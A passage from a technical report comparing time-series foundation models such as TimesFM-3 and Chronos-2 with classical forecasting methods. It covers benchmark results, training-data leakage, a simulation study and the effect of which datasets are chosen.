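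Timeouts had little effect. AutoARIMA and the ensemble each ran out of time on four tasks. If the ensemble had done as well on those as on the other 96, its quantile skill would have been about 21.5% instead of 20.7%.

Covariates explain only a little more of Chronos-2's lead. Chronos-2 can use them, while Shchur and colleagues describe no such inputs for the classical models. Removing the covariates lowered Chronos-2's skill from 47.0% to 40.9% on the 42 tasks where they change over time. That drop would lower its overall skill to about 45%, still more than twice AutoARIMA's.

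The mix of tasks matters more. Of the 100 tasks, 46 have hourly or more frequent data, and only 17 have monthly, quarterly or yearly data, for which 1,000 steps is more than enough. When each frequency group has equal weight, Chronos-2's quantile error is 27% lower than the ensemble's, compared with 34% lower in the main results.

### The gap in late 2026

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Google Research's announcement, *TimesFM-3*, says the model forecasts several related series in a single pass and significantly outperforms other models on major benchmarks. Rival developers' tables support the claim that it led at the time. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) puts TimesFM-3 first on both leaderboards and the company's own model third. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also lists TimesFM-3 first on fev-bench, ahead of two versions of Chronos-2.

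The lead lasted only until 15 October, when Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reported that Timestral ranked first on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and a third benchmark, TIME. Timestral has 209 million parameters, compared with 331 million for TimesFM-3.

On fev-bench, TimesFM-3 has a quantile skill of 48.7%, compared with 21.3% for AutoARIMA, the best classical baseline on that measure. Its average error relative to AutoARIMA's is therefore

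$$\frac{1-0.487}{1-0.213} = 0.65,$$

or 35% lower. The two skill scores come from different sources but appear comparable, since both sources give Chronos-2 exactly 47.3%. For point forecasts, Chronos-2's error is 23% lower than the statistical ensemble's.

The gap on GIFT-Eval is harder to calculate. The Forecasting Company reports a CRPS of 0.456 for TimesFM-3, 44% below AutoARIMA's 0.811 in the 2024 paper. But Shchur and colleagues list GIFT-Eval among the benchmarks that use a geometric mean, so it may have switched from an arithmetic mean since then. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same scores, so AutoARIMA's comparable score may be below 0.811 and the gap smaller than 44%.

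These gaps are far larger than the differences among the leaders. On fev-bench, TimesFM-3's error is only 4% lower than that of The Forecasting Company's third-placed model. Small leads can be uncertain, as Shchur and colleagues show by repeatedly drawing random sets of 100 tasks from the benchmark, with replacement. In their 2025 results, Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily have ranked in the opposite order.

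### What the models have already seen

Leakage could inflate the foundation models' scores. Hyndman cites Meyer and colleagues, who examined the 401 datasets used across 22 published foundation models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any of the models' training data.

The 94% includes every dataset that at least one of the 22 models trained on, so an individual model may have seen fewer. A test set new to all 22 models could draw on only about 24 of the 401 datasets.

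GIFT-Eval comes with training data that does not overlap with its test data, but developers do not have to train on it. Aksu and colleagues acknowledge that the public versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were trained on some of the test datasets.

On fev-bench, developers must report any overlap between a task and their training data. They reported none for Chronos-2, 10% of tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and 28% for Moirai-2.0. The organisers replace a model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt. This is more generous than the seasonal naive score used when AutoARIMA runs out of time, but it hardly affects the conclusions. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had reported overlap, the ranking stayed the same, with a skill of 47.0% for Chronos-2 and 20.1% for the statistical ensemble.

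Reported leakage therefore explains almost none of the gap, but some leakage would go unreported. fev-bench's rule doesn't count training on the same data at another time step, which Meyer and colleagues would call direct leakage. It also doesn't cover indirect leakage through related series. Shchur and colleagues consider self-reporting the only practical option for a public benchmark. Forecasts made before the outcomes exist would rule out leakage, but developers would have to wait months for their scores. Researchers have since tested TimesFM-3 on simulated series and on data from after its training.

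### New data and tuned baselines in TempusBench

Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) designed *TempusBench* to address both leakage and poorly tuned baselines. Most of them work at Simulacrum, a New York company. They say their datasets are absent from the training data of all open-source foundation models released so far.

Every model with tunable settings goes through the same search. The software slides a window along the series, using the earlier part for fitting and a later part for validation. It tries every combination of settings under consideration, keeps the one with the lowest mean absolute error on the validation data, and scores it on the test data. Foundation models skip this search because they have no settings to tune at that stage.

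The table shows win rates based on mean absolute error. Relative error is the average ratio of each model's error to the seasonal naive rule's error, calculated the same way as on fev-bench.

| Model | Win rate, univariate (%) | Relative error, univariate | Win rate, covariates (%) | Relative error, covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 75.1 | 0.36 | 67.3 | 0.59 |
| Chronos-2 | 66.8 | 0.36 | 79.1 | 0.37 |
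| TabPFN-TS | 62.6 | 0.48 | 82.0 | 0.24 |
| ARIMA | 43.2 | 0.83 | 58.9 | 0.39 |
| Exponential smoothing | 42.1 | 0.91 | 45.2 | 0.98 |
| Prophet | 35.4 | 0.97 | 64.3 | 0.34 |
| Seasonal naive | 29.4 | 1.00 | 33.3 | 1.00 |
| Theta | 21.7 | 1.65 | 3.6 | 37.3 |

On single series without covariates, TiRex's average error is 56% lower than tuned ARIMA's. Prophet ranks 46th of 53 models and barely improves on the seasonal naive rule. Because 39 of the 53 models are pre-trained, ARIMA's 43.2% win rate comes mostly from comparisons with foundation models. ARIMA has a higher win rate than 11 of the 39, including all the versions of Time-MoE and MOMENT. The best foundation models therefore clearly beat ARIMA on these data, but foundation models as a class do not.

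There is less evidence than the number of models suggests. Goktas and colleagues mention 73 new datasets, but they list 72 tasks, and many share the same data. The 26 univariate tasks use 22 different series. German house prices, for example, represent both quarterly data and the sales domain. A few datasets, such as 740 records of absence from work and 517 forest fires, are unsuited to any seasonal method because the events do not occur at regular intervals.

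At least one dataset may not be new. The listed source for one multivariate task is the Electricity data from the long-horizon papers. But the task's data has 1,741 steps and 44 series, exactly the size of a water-network dataset elsewhere in the list, so the source could be mislabelled. Even new datasets can allow indirect leakage if they cover the same years as the training data. For example, the univariate tasks include the US federal funds rate and the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin, both of which move with many other financial series.

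### Theta below the seasonal naive rule

Theta's results in TempusBench are hard to reconcile with its record elsewhere. It had the best results in M3, and on fev-bench AutoTheta's MASE is 11% lower than the seasonal naive rule's. In TempusBench, Theta's error is 65% higher than the seasonal naive rule's on univariate tasks and 37 times as high on tasks with covariates.

One possible cause appears in the appendix, where Goktas and colleagues describe Theta without its usual seasonal adjustment. If they ran it that way, it could not follow any seasonal pattern. Tuning would not have fixed this, because it can choose only among the options provided.

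However, missing seasonality cannot be the whole explanation. The plain naive rule also ignores seasonality, yet its point error on fev-bench is only 17% higher than the seasonal naive rule's. Each ratio is capped at 100, so an average of 37 requires enormous errors on most of the covariate tasks. That looks like a fault in the software or data handling, not a weakness of the method.

Other models also have such results. Sundial, a foundation model, has a relative error of 93 on the univariate tasks, close to the worst possible score, but on fev-bench its point error is 25% lower than the seasonal naive rule's. The neural network N-HiTS does well on univariate tasks but has 14 times the rule's error on tasks with covariates. Goktas and colleagues write that these extreme values call for a separate discussion of failures instead of a ranking. These extreme scores should not count as evidence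 about Theta, Sundial or N-HiTS. They also slightly raise every other model's win rate, because models with such scores are easy to beat.

### Prophet with covariates

On the 24 tasks with covariates, Prophet rises to 7th of 47 models. It does even better by average error, with a relative error of 0.34. That is slightly below Chronos-2's 0.37 but well above the 0.24 of TabPFN-TS, which uses a general-purpose model for tabular data.

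Much of this probably comes from the information the models receive. The benchmark defines covariate tasks as including the covariates' future values over the forecast horizon as well as their past values. Prophet and ARIMA can use these values in a regression, and both have relative errors below 0.4. Standard exponential smoothing cannot use them, and its relative error is 0.98. TiRex also ignores covariates, and Prophet's error is 42% lower than TiRex's.

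However, many of these tasks use weather or market data, whose future values a real forecaster would not know. The 24 tasks also come from only 12 sources, and US share prices account for four of them. Prophet's rank is good evidence that a simple model with informative covariates can beat a large one without them. It is weaker evidence that Prophet would rank seventh in ordinary use, where the forecaster has to predict most covariates.

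### Missing, badly run or stripped of ensembling

Christoph Bergmeir's 2024 article *LLMs and Foundational Models: Not (Yet) as Good as Hoped* is the best-known critique of the evidence for foundation models. Hyndman calls it the strongest independent critique of the field. According to his summary, Bergmeir found that the models often performed far worse than their developers claimed. Bergmeir also found that papers often ran the statistical benchmarks poorly, selected them narrowly or left them out, and that they tested classical methods only individually, not in combination.

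Hyndman repeated the critique on 25 August 2026, six days before the release of TimesFM-3. He accepts that foundation models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, but he does not think they have yet been shown to be more accurate in general.

All three leaderboards include ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta, so the complaint about missing benchmarks no longer applies to them. Some of these baselines are still poorly set up, however, including the AutoETS intervals on fev-bench and Theta in TempusBench. Anyone who quotes only those rows will overstate the foundation models' lead.

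fev-bench makes it possible to measure the effect of ensembling. Chronos-2's point error is 27% lower than AutoARIMA's and 23% lower than the ensemble's, so leaving out the ensemble would exaggerate the lead by four percentage points. For quantile forecasts, the ensemble has no advantage over AutoARIMA in average error. GIFT-Eval's 2024 baselines and TempusBench have no statistical ensemble at all. The omission is a real flaw, but on this evidence it accounts for a small part of the gap.

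Bergmeir's article also predates the current models. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 lead the classical baselines by much more than the best foundation models did in GIFT-Eval's first results. Indirect leakage is now the hardest of the critics' objections to dismiss, because none of the three leaderboards can detect it.

Hyndman adds that an average over many domains can hide large differences on the kind of series a particular business needs to forecast. Leaderboards also rarely show how well a model handles sudden changes or irregular and missing data. Hyndman therefore advises organisations to run rolling-origin tests on their own data instead of relying on a public ranking.

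### Forecasting without fitting

Developers of foundation models promise good accuracy on many kinds of series without any fitting or model selection. Hyndman agrees that skipping these steps makes large-scale forecasting easier, particularly for teams without statistical expertise. The leaderboards largely support the developers' claim, because the leading models used the same weights on every task. TabPFN-3.5, a model for general tabular data with no additional training on time series, came sixth on fev-bench.

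Chronos-2 is also faster than the classical methods. At fev-bench's median speeds, it would take about four minutes to forecast 30,000 series once, compared with less than 20 minutes each for AutoETS and AutoTheta, 1.7 hours for AutoARIMA and 12 hours for the statistical ensemble. The comparison is rough because Chronos-2 ran on a graphics processor and the statistical methods on an ordinary 16-core server. Still, it weakens the usual argument that classical methods are cheaper, at least for the ensemble that critics recommend as the strongest benchmark. Hosting costs may also fall, since Mistral offers Timestral in four sizes, the smallest with 5 million parameters, and says that they run efficiently on ordinary processors.

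Using one model for every series is risky if it fails on easy ones. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Datadog's Toto on steady trends, repeating patterns and covariates that signal a change in advance. The models often failed to produce near-perfect forecasts, even though doing so should have been trivial. Additional training improved Chronos-2 on some of these patterns and made it worse on others. In real sensor data, the models also made too little use of covariates that gave early warning of a change. A seasonal naive forecast repeats a noise-free cycle without error, and Holt's method can extend a straight line exactly. An analyst who chooses a model for each series can use these baselines in such cases, while a company that relies on a single pre-trained model may not notice that it fails on them.

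## A simulation study of TimesFM-3 and classical methods

Ebrahim and colleagues compared forecasts from TimesFM-3 and classical methods on 7,200 new series, which they generated from nine known random processes. TimesFM-3 cannot have trained on these series because they did not exist before the experiment, so the comparison avoids the leakage that public leaderboards cannot detect. Knowing the process behind each series also makes it easier to see why a classical method failed.

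The training data for TimesFM-3 may still include series from similar processes, since Google Research trained it on more than a trillion time points, some of them synthetic. Nobody outside Google can check how similar those series are.

### Nine processes and four lengths

| Process | Behaviour | Classical family that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | Each value depends on the previous one | ARIMA |
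| ARMA(1,1) | Each value also depends on the previous error | ARIMA |
| ARIMA with drift | The level wanders and tends to rise | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA | The monthly pattern drifts from year to year | ARIMA |
| Additive ETS | Additive Holt-Winters equations with random errors | ETS |
| Level break | The level jumps by 20, 70% of the way through the history | Neither |
| Logistic growth | Growth slows and stops near 200 | Neither |
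| Intermittent demand | About 70% of the values are zero | Neither |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | The typical size of the errors rises and falls | ARIMA, for the mean only |

Each process produced 200 series at each of four lengths: 24, 48, 96 and 200 steps. The two seasonal processes have a 12-step cycle, so a step is like a month. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The 36 combinations of process and length are called scenarios.

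The classical methods were the seasonal naive rule, Theta, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and the equal-weight average of the last three. All came from Nixtla's StatsForecast package with its default settings. They received the true seasonal period, which was 12 for the two seasonal processes and 1 for the others. With a period of 1, the seasonal naive rule is the same as the plain naive rule. TimesFM-3 received only the past values.

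Ebrahim and colleagues fixed this protocol and five predictions on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts. Only file dates on their own computer support this order, because they published the protocol a day later. None of the predictions held up without qualification.

### Typical and worst cases

The study's main summary divides a method's average MASE in a scenario by the lowest average MASE that any method achieved there:

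$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average MASE of the method}}{\text{lowest average MASE in the scenario}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the method was the best. The table's last column leaves out the two seasonal processes at 24 months, where the history covers only two cycles.

| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Scenario with the worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
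| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 months | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 months | 1.62 |
| Combination | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 months | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 months | 2.72 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 months | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 | Logistic growth, 48 steps | 5.65 |

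TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method, while every classical method did badly on some series. This consistency is an advantage for a company that forecasts thousands of different series and cannot inspect each one. The advantage does not extend to foundation models in general. In a later comparison on the same series, the worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

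AutoARIMA was much closer to TimesFM-3 in accuracy than the other classical methods were. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate in 11 scenarios and AutoARIMA in 9. Four of the 11 are almost certainly the intermittent-demand scenarios, where MASE is misleading. AutoARIMA won mainly on seasonal series with at least four cycles.

The combination did worse than AutoARIMA alone, although Ebrahim and colleagues had predicted that it would be the strongest classical method. One very poor forecast can make an average much less accurate. For example, on seasonal ARIMA data with 200 months of history, AutoARIMA had a MASE of 0.89, Theta had 4.16 and the combination had 1.70. Taking the median of the three forecasts did not help overall.

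The results changed little when the researchers drew each series' parameters at random and added outliers or more extreme noise. TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest for any classical method was between 2.09 and 2.32.

### The right model with too little data

A model is correctly specified if its equations match the process that generated the data. It is estimable if the series is long enough to select and fit it reliably. AutoETS and AutoARIMA can be correctly specified without being estimable.

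The clearest example is the additive ETS process with 24 months of history. AutoETS had the true model among its candidates but scored 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. It selected a non-seasonal model for all 200 series. Seasonal naive did well because it has no parameters to estimate.

The AICc formula explains the choice. Hyndman's *R/ets.R*, the source code of R's ETS function, uses the same criterion. With 24 observations, the penalty is 7.2 for simple exponential smoothing and 136 for additive Holt-Winters. If both have additive normal errors, Holt-Winters wins only if its mean squared error is less than about one two-hundredth of the simpler model's:

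$$e^{-(136-7.2)/24} \approx 0.005.$$

With 48 months the threshold is about 0.37, which is much easier to reach. AutoETS then chose a seasonal model for every series, and its MASE fell to 0.74.

Automatic ARIMA fails for a different reason. R's version, in Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*, excludes seasonal differencing when the history has two cycles or fewer and seasonal lags when it has fewer than three, so it fits only nonseasonal models to 24 months of data. StatsForecast follows the same procedure, and Ebrahim and colleagues found that neither program selected a seasonal ARIMA model for any of these series.

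An analyst could have overridden the automatic choice. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives 17 months as the minimum for seasonal exponential smoothing, and R's ETS function will fit additive Holt-Winters to 24 months of data if the user specifies that model. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) warn in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* that reaching the minimum does not guarantee good estimates, because noisier data require more observations. The simulation study did not include a fixed-form Holt-Winters model, so it cannot show whether one would have avoided AutoETS's failure.

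ARIMA still performed poorly in a separate test where the researchers supplied the true numbers of lags and differences, leaving only the weights to estimate. With 24 months of seasonal ARIMA data, 156 of the 200 fits did not converge.

Fewer seasonal parameters might have helped. According to R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series*, a monthly pattern usually uses 11 degrees of freedom, which Fourier terms can reduce. Both simulated seasonal patterns start as a single sine wave, which needs only two coefficients, one for a sine term and one for a cosine term. ARIMA with these terms would have been a stronger baseline at 24 months, at least until the pattern drifted far.

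Even without seasonality, having to select the ARIMA model made forecasts less accurate. On AR(1) data with 24 observations, MASE was 1.49 for AutoARIMA, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.35 for ARIMA with the true form. Across all four ARIMA processes, ARIMA with the true form beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios. TimesFM-3's lead on short, simple series therefore came largely from the difficulty of choosing an ARIMA model automatically.

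### How much the known period mattered

Supplying the seasonal period gave the classical methods an advantage. In one version of the random-parameter test, they used a period of 12 only if a statistical test found seasonality. That statistical test needs three cycles, or 36 months, so with 24 months of data every classical method treated the series as non-seasonal.

AutoARIMA's error on seasonal ARIMA data at that length stayed at 2.30, because it had not used the period anyway. The seasonal naive rule's error rose from 1.09 to 4.26, which made TimesFM-3 the best method in the scenario, with an error of 1.45. AutoARIMA's ratio therefore fell from 2.1 to 1.58, even though its forecasts were no better, and its worst ratio was then about level with TimesFM-3's worst of 1.55. Much of the classical methods' poor worst-case record thus reflects how well a seasonal naive forecast does when the period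 is known.

TimesFM-3's lack of information about the seasonal period does not seem to explain AutoARIMA's lead on longer seasonal series. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the time of year as sine and cosine covariates, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal scenarios. Another way of supplying the period might work better.

### Fixed seasonality in data that drift

In the seasonal ARIMA process, each month's value starts from the value a year earlier, and changes in the pattern accumulate. The table shows the average MASE.

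| Months of history | Seasonal naive | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.03 | 4.15 | 3.60 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| 48 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 2.91 | 2.41 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 4.16 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

With four or more cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Seasonal naive also beat TimesFM-3 at every length. A comparison with only Theta or AutoETS on these data would have missed both results.

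From 48 to 200 months, Theta's error more than doubled, although it had four times as much data. Its seasonal factors are averages over the whole history, so they fall further behind a drifting pattern as the history grows. Suppose January's seasonal effect rises by 1 every year. After four years, the average is 2.5 below the effect next January. After 16 years it is 8.5 below, while repeating last January's effect would be only 1 too low. (Theta's high error at 24 months probably has another cause, since it also did badly on the additive ETS data at that length.)

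M4's Comb benchmark and a more sophisticated version of Theta failed in the same way, because both use fixed seasonal factors. Switching from multiplicative to additive factors barely helped Theta.

How much this assumption reduces accuracy depends on how far the seasonal pattern drifts. The additive ETS process also has changing seasonality, but Theta's error on it fell from 0.96 at 48 months to 0.76 at 200, which was still 11% higher than AutoETS's. With at least four seasonal cycles of data, AutoARIMA was again more accurate than TimesFM-3, by 4% to 12%.

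Ebrahim and colleagues did not test Prophet. It would probably do badly on the seasonal ARIMA data with long histories, because its seasonal curve weights old and new years equally. Holt-Winters with a suitable $\gamma$ could follow much of the drift in the seasonal pattern.

### A fault in AutoETS

AutoETS's error of 2.41 at 96 months is partly due to its software. R's ETS function had an error of 1.04 on the same 200 series. StatsForecast's optimiser set the seasonal smoothing parameter close to zero, while R's set it high, which fitted the data much better. The near-zero value kept AutoETS's seasonal terms nearly fixed, in effect the same weakness that Theta has.

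Such faults can occur because the optimiser searches for the best parameters step by step and can stop too early. R-bloggers' *Comparing HoltWinters() and ets()* describes the surface it searches as bumpy, with many local optima. In StatsForecast's support channel, the user Riabenko reported that the package and R selected different models for a well-known airline passenger series. The reply was that AutoETS should mirror R's function, but that differences in optimisation can change the selected model.

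AutoETS's worst ratio, 3.50, comes from the 24-month series, and the fault does not explain it. R did even worse on those series, with an error of 3.95. The fault also affects the combination, which includes AutoETS. Outside the two-cycle scenarios, the combination's worst ratio is 2.08, on these same 96-month series.

In the other seven seasonal scenarios, the two programs' ETS errors differed by less than 10%. Large errors therefore seem uncommon, but GIFT-Eval and fev-bench also use Nixtla's software. Their organisers could check a sample of the AutoETS results against R, since any such fault would otherwise recur in every comparison on a leaderboard.

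### A jump in the level

In the simulated break, the level jumps before the forecast begins, so methods can adapt to it, and most did. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate at 48 and 96 steps, by about 5% and 4%, and AutoETS was the most accurate at 24 and 200 steps.

Theta was the exception, with a MASE of 1.33 on 24 observations, compared with 0.77 for AutoETS. A sudden jump tilts the straight line that Theta fits to the history, even if the series is flat before and after it. For a jump of 20 after 70% of the history, the line's slope is roughly $25/n$ per step, where $n$ is the length of the history. Theta's forecast continues at half that slope, so it drifts by about 0.5 per step with 24 observations. With 200 observations the drift is only 0.06 per step, and Theta's error was within 2% of AutoETS's.

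The break did much more damage to the classical prediction intervals. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of outcomes, because the methods treated the jump as ordinary noise and overestimated future errors. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of outcomes. An order based on the classical 90% quantile would have left a shop with far too much stock.

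### Growth that levels off

The logistic series tests the assumption that a trend continues in a straight line. Its growth peaks at 3.6 per step and then slows. No method performed best at more than one length.

| Steps of history | Naive | Theta | AutoETS | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.42 | 3.18 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 48 | 4.24 | 2.26 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 96 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
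| 200 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Which trend assumption works best depends on where the series is on its growth curve. At 24 steps, growth is near its fastest, so Theta underestimates it by halving the trend. At 96 steps, growth is slowing, and Theta has the lowest error. At 200 steps, growth has stopped, and repeating the last value works best. Prophet's logistic trend has the right shape for these data, but the analyst would have to supply the ceiling.

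Ebrahim and colleagues generated the nine processes again with a longer forecast horizon of 48 steps, and the foundation models failed on the logistic series. With 200 steps of history, the series had levelled off near 200 before the forecast began and stayed there, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, TimesFM-2.5's to 98 and Chronos-2's to 146. Their MASE over the 48 steps was 8.4, 12.2 and 5.3, compared with 1.1 for the naive rule and 2.5 for AutoARIMA.

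The cause is unknown. For a product with steady sales, such forecasts would predict an imminent drop of roughly a quarter to a half. Comparing these forecasts with a naive one would reveal the problem immediately.

On the other eight processes, TimesFM-3 also lost its worst-case advantage at longer horizons. Its worst ratio was 1.31 over the first 12 steps, compared with 2.11 for AutoARIMA, but 1.80 over steps 25 to 48, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA. In the median scenario, TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method over those later steps. The main result therefore applies only to horizons of up to about two years of monthly data.

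### Forecasts close to zero

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but always forecasting zero gave an even lower MASE.

The process explains why. Demand occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units when it does, so the mean is 1.5 units per period and the median is zero. A constant forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 1.5. The correct mean, 1.5, has an expected absolute error of

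$$0.7 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times 3.52 = 2.1,$$

where 3.52 is the average distance between 1.5 and the size of a demand. MASE therefore favours the useless forecast by about 29%. A shop that followed it would never order anything.

TimesFM-3's point forecast is a median, so it was close to zero. The table gives the range over the four lengths. RMSSE, the squared-error measure used in M5, rewards forecasts of the mean rather than the median.

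| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.92–1.00 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Mean of the history | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |

Averaging TimesFM-3's quantiles makes its point forecast about as good as the mean of the history. Methods designed for intermittent demand also had a higher MASE and a lower RMSSE than TimesFM-3's median forecast. One such method is Croston's, which forecasts the size of demands and the time between them separately.

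The quantile scores depend just as much on the choice of baseline. TimesFM-3's pinball loss was about 15% lower than that of the general classical methods, which assume normally distributed errors and so allow negative demand. Taking quantiles directly from past observations, as *Low-hanging fruit* suggests, did slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. However, the simulated demands are independent of one another, which is the ideal case for this method, and real demand often has trends or busy periods.

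### M4 series with long and short histories

To test the methods on real data, Ebrahim and colleagues drew 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least 120 observations each and forecast the contest's official 18-month test period. They repeated the test with only the last 24 or 48 months of history.

| Method | OWA, full history | MASE, 24 months | MASE, 48 months | MASE, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
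| TiRex | 0.855 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Combination | 0.868 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| AutoETS | 0.900 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Theta | 0.926 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

With full histories, TimesFM-3 scored about the same as the entries that placed fifth to seventh in M4 (0.858 to 0.864). The top four M4 entries did better, including FFORMA (0.831) and Smyl's hybrid (0.848). These gaps are small, and a test on the methods' ranks found no significant difference between the best of them and either TimesFM-3 or the classical combination.

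The results with truncated histories support the argument about estimability. With 24 months of history, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's and 5% lower than the combination's. With 48 months, its error matched the combination's, and with full histories it was only 1% lower than AutoARIMA's. How well a foundation model compares with classical methods on monthly data depends heavily on how much history the test provides. The researchers did not check whether the differences at 24 months were statistically significant.

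The combination performed much better here than in the simulation. Real series mix several kinds of behaviour, so a single wrong assumption may do less harm than on a pure simulated process. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against using statistical ensembles as baselines.

Leakage is again possible because M4 has been public for years. Google's documented training collection excludes the monthly M4 data, but outsiders cannot inspect the synthetic part.

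### Economic data from 2025 and 2026

The study's last test used 101 monthly American economic series from FRED-MD, a public database. Every method received 240 months of data ending in December 2024 and forecast January 2025 through June 2026.

AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the combination followed with 0.556, AutoETS had 0.572 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607. TimesFM-3 beat only seasonal naive, which had 0.896, by a statistically significant margin, and no method was significantly better than TimesFM-3. Its average was higher because of a few series in which it extended a recent movement too far, such as the fall in short-term interest rates in 2024. Its median error was 0.426, close to AutoARIMA's 0.411.

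This is the study's best evidence of how TimesFM-3 performs on real data it is unlikely to have seen. It is not conclusive, because Google released the model two months after the test period ended and could have trained it on data from that period. The listed real-world training sources stop in November 2023, but leakage can be ruled out only if that list is complete. The test is also small, and all 101 series describe the same economy over the same 18 months, so one unusual event could affect many of them.

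### Limits and practical costs

A forecaster cannot use the simulation to choose a method for a particular series. Ebrahim and colleagues matched each M4 series with the ten simulated series most similar to it in features such as trend and seasonality. They then used the results on those ten to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with AutoARIMA on that series. The correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.06.

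The simulated series are also cleaner and less varied than real ones. The only seasonal period is 12, so the study has no daily or hourly data with several cycles, where Prophet's ability to combine them might help. It includes no holidays, prices or related series, and it does not test TimesFM-3's ability to forecast several series together.

AutoARIMA was the strongest single classical method but also the slowest. It took 2.4 seconds per series of 96 months on one processor core, compared with 0.11 seconds for AutoETS and 0.009 for Theta. TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds per series on an ordinary processor, using 12 threads. At these speeds, 30,000 such series would take about 20 hours with AutoARIMA on one core and 24 minutes with TimesFM-3 on 12 threads.

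However, many companies cannot use TimesFM-3 as released, because its licence excludes commercial and production use without a separate agreement. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are licensed for commercial use, but in the simulation TimesFM-2.5's worst ratio (2.18) was only slightly better than AutoARIMA's (2.22), and Chronos-2's (2.75) was worse.

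## How the choice of datasets and domain changes the ranking

In the simulation study, the best method depended on the process that generated a series and the length of its history. Researchers rarely know the process behind real data, but they choose the datasets, and that choice can determine which method ranks first.

### Picking a few datasets

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much choosing datasets selectively can improve a method's apparent rank in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They compared seven classical methods (the seasonal naive rule, a random walk with drift, simple exponential smoothing, ETS, ARIMA, Theta and Croston's method) with six neural ones. The neural methods were a basic recurrent network, the convolutional network TCN, DeepAR, Informer, and two newer networks without attention, TiDE and N-HiTS. N-HiTS is a successor to N-BEATS that processes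 each series at several time resolutions.

The data came from M3, M4, M5, tourism, employment, road traffic, Wikipedia and two of the ETT sets. The researchers ranked all the methods by sMAPE on subsets of a given size and looked for the subsets on which each method did best. The paper's text mentions thirteen datasets, but its table lists fourteen. Even thirteen datasets give 715 possible subsets of four.

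Depending on which four datasets are chosen, 6 of the 13 methods (46%) could appear most accurate, and 10 (77%) could appear in the top three. With three datasets, those counts rise to 7 and 12. Using six datasets instead of three cut the number of possible winners by about 40%. Papers that introduce neural models typically use three to six datasets.

These figures show what a researcher could do by choosing datasets selectively, not how often researchers do this. A method counts as a possible winner even if it comes first on only one of the 715 four-dataset subsets, and a random choice would be unlikely to pick that subset.

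N-HiTS and ETS had the best median ranks across all the datasets. ETS ranked more consistently, apart from one 12th place, while N-HiTS dropped as low as 10th. TCN and Informer ranged from first to last. Roque and colleagues conclude that classical methods are less sensitive to the choice of data. But some of the variation is probably noise, because each ETT set in this experiment has only one series, whereas the monthly M4 data have 48,000.

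Some classical results may also be worse than they should be. The paper's table lists the daily datasets with a frequency of 365, and Roque and colleagues do not state which seasonal period the classical methods used. A period of 365 days would miss the weekly cycle, since the same date last year usually falls one weekday earlier. It would not work at all on the traffic and Wikipedia data, because those series average only 366 days and holding back the last 30 leaves less than one cycle.

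### Where the lead of N-HiTS shrinks

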